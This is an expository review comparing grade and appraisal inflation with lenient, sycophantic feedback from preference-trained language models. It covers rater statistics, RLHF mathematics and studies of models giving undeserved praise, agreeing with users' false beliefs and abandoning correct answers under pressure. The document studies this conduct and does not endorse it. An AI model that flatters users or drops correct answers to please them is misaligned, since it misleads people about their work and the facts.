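# Lenient feedback from preference-trained language models, compared with grade and appraisal inflation

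## What leniency is, and how people and models learn to give feedback

Leniency is a rater's tendency to judge work more favourably than a stated reference standard warrants, and severity is the opposite. A rater is anyone or anything that judges work, such as a teacher, a manager, a paid annotator, a user or a language model. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, traces psychologists' concern about human raters back to 1922, when Kingsbury warned of "high markers" and "low markers" among people who rate employees.

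Teachers and managers tend to give higher grades and job appraisals when they are accountable to the people they assess. Companies train language models partly on what people prefer to read, so the models may come to judge users' work too kindly for a similar reason. It is an open question whether they do, and how far the comparison with teachers and managers holds.

Suppose a student has written an essay that a careful exam board would mark at 50 out of 100. She shows it to her teacher, whose course she will rate anonymously in three weeks, and to her mentor at a part-time job, a manager who will give her next appraisal face to face. She also pastes it into a chatbot. The teacher gives it 60. The mentor calls it solid. The chatbot calls it a thoughtful piece with a clear argument and suggests two small edits. All three responses look kinder than a 50, but only the teacher's is on the same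 scale as the board's. Leniency is a tendency, so a single essay cannot establish it. Measuring it takes several pieces of work and some marks to compare against.

### Five essays

The marks below are invented. The student's essay is B.

| Essay | Trusted mark | Lenient rater | Compressing rater | Drifting rater, January | Drifting rater, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
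| B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 65 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Best minus worst | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Correlation with trusted marks | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lenient rater adds ten marks to everything. The compressing rater uses too narrow a part of the scale, so weak and strong work receive similar marks. The compressing rater's average is exactly right, but essay A, which is weak, gets ten marks too many, and essay E, which is strong, gets ten too few. A's writer, who sees only her own mark, would think this rater was lenient. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, distinguish leniency, which affects the level of marks, from compression, which affects their spread. They also point out that marks can bunch anywhere on a scale, including the top, where a rater is both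 lenient and compressing.

Leniency drift is a change towards leniency over time. The drifting rater marks the same five essays correctly in January and ten marks too high in June. The June marks are identical to the lenient rater's, so someone who sees only those marks can't tell whether this rater has become lenient or always was.

Inflation is a rise in marks over time that better work does not explain. Drift can cause it, but average marks can also rise while every rater's standards stay the same, if students move into courses with easier marking. The U.S. Department of Education lists that kind of self-selection as a main driver of grade inflation, along with teachers' responses to student demand. *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, by the college's dean of undergraduate education (Claybaugh, 2025), reports that As made up 24% of grades in 2005 and 60.2% in 2025. Those figures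 show compression at the top of the scale. To conclude that grades are inflated, Claybaugh needs the further premise that less than 60.2% of the work is of "exceptional quality", which is how Harvard's guidelines define an A. The Hechinger Report reports that grades across American schools have risen while standardised test scores have stagnated or fallen, which suggests that better work does not explain the rise. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because tests and grades measure somewhat different things.

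The correlations in the bottom row of the table don't reflect leniency or compression. A correlation compares each mark with the rater's own average and divides by the rater's own spread, so neither the level nor the spread of the marks affects it. Any rater whose marks equal *a* + *b* × (trusted mark), with *b* above zero, gets a perfect correlation of 1. The lenient rater has *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, and the compressing rater has *a* = 30 and *b* = 0.5. Someone choosing a rater by correlation alone would have no reason to prefer the accurate one.

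In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. Every model's marks correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56, but the models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. The human marks are slightly unreliable because each essay received only one score, from an online correction service, but the spread between models does not depend on them.

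Agreement statistics do somewhat better than correlation, but they don't show which way a rater errs. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) note that a model that raises every score by a point and one that pulls every score towards the middle can get similar agreement figures, although subtracting a constant corrects only the first. They tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,000 American school essays marked from 1 to 6. Kimi-K2.6's average score was within 0.01 of the human average, but the model still pulled scores towards the middle. Across the models, essays that humans had marked 1 received 2.15 on average, and those marked 6 received 4.00. Some of this compression comes from noise in the human marks, since a few essays get a 1 through a rater's mistake. Sunkavalli used a second human rater to remove this effect from four sets of English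 essays, and the compression remained in two, disappeared in one and reversed in one.

So far we have taken the trusted marks as given, but how lenient a rater appears depends on where those marks come from. McNeal reviews the usual choices. Comparing a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale assumes that the people rated are average, which may be false at a firm that hires carefully. A panel of experts working under good conditions is better but slow. Many researchers settle for the mean of several ordinary raters, but if all of those raters are lenient, their mean will be too high, and a chatbot that is equally lenient will appear to have no leniency.

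Test designers handle differences between raters by giving severity its own term. In the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, the log-odds that a rater awards category *k* instead of the one below it are

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

where θ is the person's ability, δ the difficulty of the task, λ the rater's severity and τₖ the threshold for that category. A lenient rater has a low λ. Estimating λ requires raters who overlap on the same work, and even overlap fails if they all move together: *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) concedes that a drift shared by its reviewers would look just like a change in the thing reviewed. The remedy is an anchor set, a fixed set of work with trusted marks that a rater marks again from time to time. For models the same paper adds a rule worth keeping, that each new version of a model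 counts as a new rater.

### Who judges whom

At the end of term, students rate the teachers who mark them. Harvard's faculty voted in 2008 to make these ratings compulsory, and Claybaugh reports that teaching fellows and untenured staff now fear losing jobs over low scores. In the college's own data, however, grades only weakly predict a course's ratings, and workload does not predict them at all. But teachers act on what they believe, so they can still feel pressure to mark leniently even if strict marking mostly goes unpunished.

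Managers rate employees in appraisals, but employees often don't formally rate their managers in return, so they have less influence over them. McNeal lists reasons managers rate leniently: a low rating may hurt an employee's pay or chance of promotion, the team's ratings may reflect on the manager, and the manager may want to avoid an angry reaction.

Feedback from a preference-trained model involves two judgements, made at different times and usually by different parties. Raters judge the model's answers during training, and the model later assesses a user's work. Some months before our student opened the chatbot, a paid worker may have read two comments on somebody else's essay and picked one. Training then pushed the model towards comments of that kind, and the model now comments on her essay. The worker did not write the first essay and has nothing to fear from whoever did. This is the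 biggest difference from the classroom, and any argument that applies findings about teachers to models has to account for it.

The difference shrinks when a company trains on its own users' reactions, because the person whose work the model judges is then also judging the model, much as students rate the people who grade them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as an additional training signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy; it includes false agreement and undeserved praise, which need separate measurement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift, but the company had changed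 several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert records the same worry about paid workers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which lists as an open question whether the person who writes a request should also choose between the answers.

Leniency can enter at either step. In step one, a rater choosing between a candid comment and a flattering one may pick the flattering one. Even if no rater does, the model can still be lenient in step two. It may have imitated polite examples, or it may be poor at telling weak work from middling work and so place everything near the middle. It may also respond to cues about the author. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants of that time to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The comments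 were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. The study observed step two, so it doesn't by itself show what happened at step one.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers begin with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of Italy and responds with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in the training data. Given our student's essay, a base model might continue with a second essay or an examiner's scathing report.

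Developers then train the model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's examples come from people and from existing models. After this stage, the model responds to a request for comments with comments, in the manner of the examples.

Then the model writes two or more answers to one request, and a rater chooses between them. Developers ask for a choice because, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The winning answer is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong, or both may overpraise the essay they comment on. Some companies let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss, so a comment chosen because it seemed slightly warmer can count as much as one chosen because it was far more useful.

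From many such choices developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If a lenient comment scores 0.4 above a candid one, the formula predicts that about 60 raters in 100 will choose the lenient one. The reward gap is the average difference in score between lenient and candid answers. Only differences in score affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. A rater's general liking for everything the model writes therefore has no effect on what the model learns, for the same reason that correlation did not reveal the lenient rater in the table. A preference for lenient comments over candid ones, if raters have it, does carry over from step one.

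In the last stage, optimisation, the model writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Optimisation pressure is how strongly this process favours high-scoring answers over what the model would have said before, and researchers can use formal models to calculate how much it magnifies a small reward gap. The stages from comparison to optimisation are together called preference training, and the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as a one-stage alternative. Companies repeat the training cycle with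 fresh comparisons and revised reward models.

Human approval is now one training signal among several. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) summarises Constitutional AI, in which a language model produces the preference data from a list of principles that people wrote. Other developers break quality into a rubric and have an AI rater score each item. For mathematics and code, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a program can often check the result, so the check does not depend on anyone's taste. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions both paid workers who do "preference selection" and a written constitution that describes the values training aims for. Developers have not disclosed how they balance human and AI preferences when training the newest models.

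No program can check whether an essay deserved the comment "a clear argument", so the training signal for essay feedback has to come from a person or another model. An AI rater may have learned from the people who trained it to favor warm comments.

There are three competing answers to the opening question. The first is that training on approval makes feedback lenient, because raters reward pleasant comments and optimisation then strengthens whatever they reward. The second is that leniency appears only in some cases and has other causes. Rangel and Davalos provide some early support for this, since 12 of their 18 models marked below the human average while others marked above it. The third is that generous feedback is often earned or useful. One reply to Harvard, The Teaching Professor's *It's Not Grade Inflation If Students Are Learning*, makes this argument in its title.

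## The case that training on approval makes feedback lenient

Training on approval can make a model's feedback lenient even when the raters are honest and unafraid. A slight preference for kind comments is enough, even if it is too small for the raters to notice. The reward model learns to score kind comments slightly higher, and training applies that difference repeatedly, so the model can end up far more lenient than its raters.

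A slightly lenient teacher gives slightly lenient marks, but the size of a model's bias depends on how strongly it was trained to win approval as well as on how biased its raters were. The argument is therefore worth taking seriously even if most raters are fairly sensible most of the time.

We can largely work out mathematically how optimisation affects a given rater preference, under assumptions that we can state. Showing that raters do prefer lenient feedback requires evidence about people, and most of the existing evidence concerns agreement rather than praise.

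### What Anthropic's raters rewarded

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful, better written or closer to what the user already believed. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from those labels. It was right on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the labels seem to capture these raters' tastes reasonably well.

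With everything else equal, no single feature shifted an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the data encouraged both agreeing with the user and being right, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

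Sharma and colleagues then optimised answers against the Claude 2 reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on this dataset. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising N from 1 to 32 made the chosen answer less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the poem mistakes became more common. So did what they call feedback sycophancy, which is how much the model's comments differ between work the user claims to like and work the user claims to dislike. In a second training run, with another assistant and another reward model, feedback sycophancy rose again and the model deferred more to users' wrong answers, but the poem mistakes showed no clear trend.

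Feedback sycophancy is the only one of these measures that concerns comments on a piece of work. It rose in both training runs, which is the strongest evidence in the study for the first answer. But it measures the difference between feedback on work the user likes and feedback on work the user dislikes. That difference can grow because the model becomes kinder about the work the user likes or harsher about the work the user dislikes, so a model could score high without being lenient on average.

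The models were already somewhat sycophantic when the training runs began, so earlier stages must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues reply that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have removed it during training, and this one did not. They also added a request for honest answers to the text the reward model scored. Selecting answers by these scores produced less sycophancy than selecting by the ordinary scores.

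A further experiment used 266 common misconceptions, comparing a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against one that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't check the answers online. Some of their errors probably reflect ignorance rather than a preference for flattery, since a rater who can't tell which answer is right may choose the better written one. Similarly, a paid rater who has skimmed a stranger's essay may not know whether it deserves the comment "a clear argument", and so may judge the feedback by its tone and polish.

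### How optimisation enlarges a preference

These results are mixed, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) state precisely when optimisation increases a behaviour and when it reduces it, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Fix one request, such as our student's request for comments on her essay. Before preference training, the model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*). Shapira and colleagues call this the base policy, but it usually describes a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so "starting model" is a safer name. The reward model gives the answer a score *r*(*y*). Training looks for new probabilities π that make the average score high without moving too far from π₀:

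maximise E_π[*r*] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the penalty for moving. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from π₀ and equals zero when they match. The number β is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the cheaper it is to move in pursuit of a higher score. The solution is

π_β(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over the starting model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for *r* and put the result into the objective, which becomes (1/β)[log *Z* − KL(π ‖ π_β)]. Since *Z* doesn't depend on π and KL is never negative, the best choice is π = π_β. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and an answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero.

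Now take any behaviour that we can put a number on, and call it *g*(*y*). For leniency, let *g* be 1 for a lenient reply and 0 for a candid one, so that its average is the share of lenient replies. After training that average is E₀[*g*e^(β*r*)] / *Z*, where E₀ means the average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the old average gives

E_β[*g*] − E₀[*g*] = (E₀[*g*e^(β*r*)] − E₀[*g*] · *Z*) / *Z* = Cov₀(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

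This is the covariance theorem. Because *Z* is positive, training makes the model more lenient exactly when lenient replies tend to have higher values of e^(β*r*) among the starting model's answers. The derivation doesn't depend on what *g* measures, so it applies equally to false agreement, length or bullet points.

When β is small, e^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change simplifies to roughly

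β × *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ

where *p* is the share of replies that were lenient at the start and Δ is the reward gap (lenient minus candid). A positive gap makes the model more lenient and a negative gap makes it less so. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the starting model is lenient half the time, and it vanishes when the model is never lenient or always is.

Suppose raters choose the lenient reply over the candid one 62% of the time. The reward gap is then log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose also that the starting model is lenient in 30% of its replies, and that all lenient replies get one score and all candid replies get the same lower score. Training multiplies the odds of a lenient reply by e^(0.5β). The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 1 they become 0.43 × 1.65 = 0.71, or a lenient share of 41%. At β = 4 they become 0.43 × 7.39 = 3.17, or a share of 76%.

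| Optimisation pressure (β) | Lenient replies if raters choose them 62% of the time | Lenient replies if raters choose them 56% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 35% |
| 2 | 54% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 53% |
| 8 | 96% | 75% |

The right-hand column uses the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. That preference is modest, but it raises the model's rate of leniency from 30% to 75% if β is high enough. Halving the gap and doubling β leaves the result almost unchanged, because only their product matters, so even a small preference can have a large effect. At β = 1, a model that started out lenient half the time would end up lenient 62% of the time in the left-hand column, exactly the rate at which raters preferred leniency, while a higher β would exaggerate their preference.

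Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without any training. Let *U*(*y*) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than *y*. Picking the best of N answers changes the average of *g* by

N × Cov₀(*g*, *U*^(N−1))

Here only the ranking of the answers matters. If every lenient draft scored even slightly above every candid one, the best of four would be lenient unless all four were candid. That happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, so the share of lenient answers again rises from 30% to 76%. Real scores overlap, which makes the change smaller. The formula also explains how Sharma and colleagues could see some sycophancy fall, because the correcting drafts in that experiment must have tended to rank higher.

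### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation enlarges a gap that is already there. To trace the gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each pair, take the probability *P* that raters prefer the lenient reply and turn it into log-odds. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average:

*B* = average of log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over mixed pairs

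If raters' choices follow the standard reward formula exactly, each of these log-odds equals a difference in score, so *B* equals the reward gap. The sign of *B* then determines the direction in which light optimisation shifts the model's behaviour.

A model doesn't always become more lenient when raters usually prefer lenient comments. Suppose nine lenient comments in ten each beat a candid one 60% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters still choose the lenient comment in 54% of pairs. But the rare heavy losses outweigh the many mild wins, so *B* is about −0.09, and light optimisation makes the model slightly less lenient. People do seem to react to gushing in this way. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated the quality of replies to people in personal and work conflicts. Ratings rose from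 critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for sycophantic ones.

Strong optimisation can also make feedback less lenient, even when lenient comments score higher on average. If every lenient comment scores 1, nine candid comments in ten score 0, and the tenth is unusually useful and scores 2, the average reward gap is 0.8 in favour of leniency. At β = 1, the share of lenient replies rises from 30% to about 42%. At β = 3, it falls to 17%, because exponential weighting increasingly favours the few best comments, which are candid. This suggests that a preference-trained model could give honest feedback even if candid comments are less popular on average, as long as some of them are excellent.

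Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the ideal solution separately for every request. They relax one of these assumptions. If the reward formula fits the raters imperfectly, the gap is still positive as long as

*B* > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities stay between 20% and 80%, the bias in the worked example survives an average error of nearly eight percentage points.

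Treating each request separately is harder to defend, because a real reward model generalises from one request to another. If raters reward deserved praise of good essays, the model could learn to score praise highly for bad essays too. Feedback could then become lenient even if raters never rewarded undeserved praise.

### The test, and a conjecture about who rates

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with known answers to measure how often reward gaps occur. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate, and three public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, which is common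 enough to matter, though the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. Using a separate model, they applied best-of-N sampling to prompts with positive and negative gaps. As N grew, agreement with the user's error rose in the positive group and fell in the negative group, as the theory predicts. This match is partly built in, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. The result is still informative, because a gap measured on answers that one model wrote to order predicted how another model's ordinary answers would change. They also compared two versions of Llama 3 and found that the one trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one.

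The reward models were small, between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and commercial ones may behave differently. The paper also acknowledges a confound, which is that an instruction to support the user produces warmer answers as well as more agreement, and the study doesn't control for length or warmth. This is a nuisance in a study of false beliefs but more interesting for leniency, since whether reward models score an encouraging style more highly is close to what we want to know. The experiment can't separate the effect of that style from the effect of agreement.

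Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why raters prefer agreement to correction. A rater may find the agreeing answer more supportive of the user, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Or she may share the belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct to her. A shared belief is most likely when the rater wrote the request herself. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that companies that let people rate answers to their own requests will get more sycophantic models than companies that use independent raters.

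The conjecture seems even more plausible for essays than for facts. The student probably thinks her argument is clear, so she finds a comment praising its clarity both accurate and pleasant to read. A stranger paid to rate the comment has neither reason to favour it. If the conjecture is right, the risk of lenient feedback is greatest when a company trains on its own users' reactions, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

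### Do raters reward undeserved praise?

The algebra still holds if *g* is set to 1 for undeserved praise, but the sign of the reward gap may differ, because it depends on how raters judge praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, argue that praise is a separate behaviour from agreement and emotional validation. A model can disagree with a user and still praise her too much, or sympathise with her feelings without evaluating her. They count praise as excessive when it exceeds what the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability warrant. On this account, evidence that raters like agreement is only indirect evidence about leniency.

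*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the largest recent study of preference data. It graded answers in three datasets for validation, meaning how far they endorsed the user's claim, and separately recorded whether the claim deserved endorsement. The figures below are margins in percentage points, calculated as how often the preferred answer was more validating minus how often it was less validating.

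| Dataset | Who chose | All pairs | Valid claims about the user's actions or work | Unverifiable claims about the user's actions or work | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +15.1 | +8.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 | +11.5 | +7.9 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.1 | −1.5 | −2.3 |

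Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter, because the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where validation is appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares sycophancy at successive stages of training, and its title suggests the same view.

Even a weak preference for validation can have a large effect when a model is optimised for it. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the worked example at β = 4, these win rates raise the share of lenient replies from 30% to about 64% for either of the first two datasets, but only to 39% for Community Alignment. This is a rough illustration, since the answers in a pair differ in much besides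 validation, but it shows that a margin of ten points isn't negligible and that the choice of raters could matter a great deal.

The columns on the user's actions and work are the closest to essay feedback. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters favoured validation even when nobody could verify the claim, though less strongly than when the claim was valid. The column on moral claims fits the author-rater conjecture fairly well, because the widest margin for endorsing an invalid claim is in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own requests. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture.

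People also prefer warmth in other preference data. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, sorted answers by tone in *Sentiment Control* and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The 64% is slightly higher than the preference in the worked example. But an answer can be enthusiastic about a recipe, for example, without praising the user, and Arena notes that better answers may also happen to be more positive. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In essay feedback, the indirect language may matter as much as the validation, because heavily softened criticism is easy to read as approval.

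In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to flatter the user, for example by calling the question insightful, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority preferred the flattering version only about half the time. Four reward models trained on public preference data showed a similar lack of preference. This is the most direct evidence on flattery, and it counts against the first answer. However, the judges had not taken part in the conversations, so the flattery was not directed at them.

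People who talk to a model about their own views and problems tend to prefer sycophantic replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

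Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that penalties for candour can be larger than rewards for extra flattery. They gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. On a five-point scale, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction than the version with no special instructions. Versions told to be more sycophantic did no better than that default version, which was already quite agreeable. If raters behave like this, preference training would make a blunt model more agreeable but have little further effect after that, a milder outcome than in the worked example. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or its manner. The respect and satisfaction ratings also come from the policy discussions, not from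 their separate study in which 198 people received feedback on emails they had written.

In none of these experiments did raters read a weak piece of work and choose between an accurate comment and an overgenerous one. People do seem to reward warmth when a conversation is about them, so writers would probably reward generous comments on their own essays. The case that independent raters would do the same is much weaker, and the best-controlled comparison showed no preference for flattery.

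AI raters may favour flattery more than human raters do. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer to the plain one roughly 75–85% of the time. A reward model fitted to an 80% preference would have a reward gap of about 1.4 between the two answers, enough to take the model in the worked example from 30% to 63% at β = 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose rubric emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with a model trained on a rubric that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was only 2.95 percentage points higher when the rubric emphasised these values, even though the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. When they picked values at random, some increased sycophancy and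 others reduced it.

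## The case that leniency is local and has other causes

According to the second answer, only some preference-trained models are lenient, and only about some kinds of work. Others mark severely, and the causes lie in particular datasets and training recipes rather than in approval generally. Raters and reward models reward truth as well as agreement, and correcting answers outscored agreeing ones on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. Defenders of this view also argue that post-training, which is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant, pushes different models in different directions. They add that much of the change comes before preference training begins.

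Nearly all of the evidence concerns false agreement rather than praise, because researchers can easily check whether a model has dropped a right answer.

### When the change happens

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the base versions of five models with their instruct versions, which have been through post-training. They asked multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with one of seven kinds of misleading cue. One kind is a user saying she thinks the answer is C. Another is a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen C. A third is a set of solved examples at the start of the prompt, in which a meaningless detail, the word "squares" at the end of the question, is paired with the wrong option. A flip occurs when the model answers correctly without the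 cue but chooses the cue's wrong option when the cue is present.

| Model | Flips, base version | Flips, instruct version | Base as a share of instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

These are counts rather than rates, and the base models gave fewer usable answers. Those two facts exaggerate the contrast but don't fully explain it. Llama's base version flipped on 11 pairs and kept the right answer on 3,162, while its instruct version flipped on 5,953 and kept the right answer on 6,733.

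The comparison so far shows only that post-training as a whole matters. Gupta and colleagues also tested one model, OLMo 2 7B, at each stage of training, using the versions its developers released. Among questions the model could answer without a cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base version to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. They don't report flip rates for the later stages, so we can't tell how much preference training added. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to distinguish flips from non-flips. It scored 0.755 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.759 in the final model (0.5 is chance), so the internal pattern was about as easy to detect before preference training as after it.

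Only one of the seven cues involves the user's beliefs. Following a meaningless pattern in solved examples doesn't please anyone. Fine-tuning may have made the model give more weight to everything in a prompt, including things it should ignore. That would be a side effect of learning to follow instructions and need not involve approval.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested later training stages of the same OLMo 2 model. After a correct answer, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The model abandoned more correct answers after direct preference optimisation than after fine-tuning, and more again in its final version. In Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, the fine-tuned version abandoned the most, and direct preference optimisation reduced the number. The effect of the later stages therefore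 depends on the training recipe.

Yao and colleagues also explain why studies of this kind disagree. Before the user says anything, the model favours its own answer over the wrong one by a lead, measured in log-odds. The user's claim pushes the log-odds towards the wrong answer, and the model can switch to that answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and gets a push of 1.5, while its instruct version has a lead of 4 and gets a push of 3. Only the base model switches, although the claim moved the instruct version twice as far. In their tests, post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large.

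Yao and colleagues found that instruct versions changed their answers less often than base versions when the claim came before the question. This is hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' counts, since the two studies share several base models. Base models' scores probably depend a good deal on the prompt and on which answers the researchers can use. The jump at fine-tuning is large, but the near-zero starting point is less certain than it appears in the table.

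The advice tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* are more similar to essay feedback. They score whether a reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should question. The study follows three models whose developers published the intermediate versions.

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
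| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

If soft, validating replies to requests for advice resemble soft comments on essays, most of the softness was there before preference training. The study also tests how often models give up correct answers and how often they echo the user's opinions. In all nine combinations of test and model, the fine-tuned version already scored at least 92% as high as the version after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise after fine-tuning was in how often OLMo 3 echoed opinions, which rose 2.2 points in preference training and 11.7 in the next stage, where the reward is meant to come from checking answers rather than from preferences.

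To see where the habit might come from, the researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that goes with agreeing, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples did, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Still, in all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

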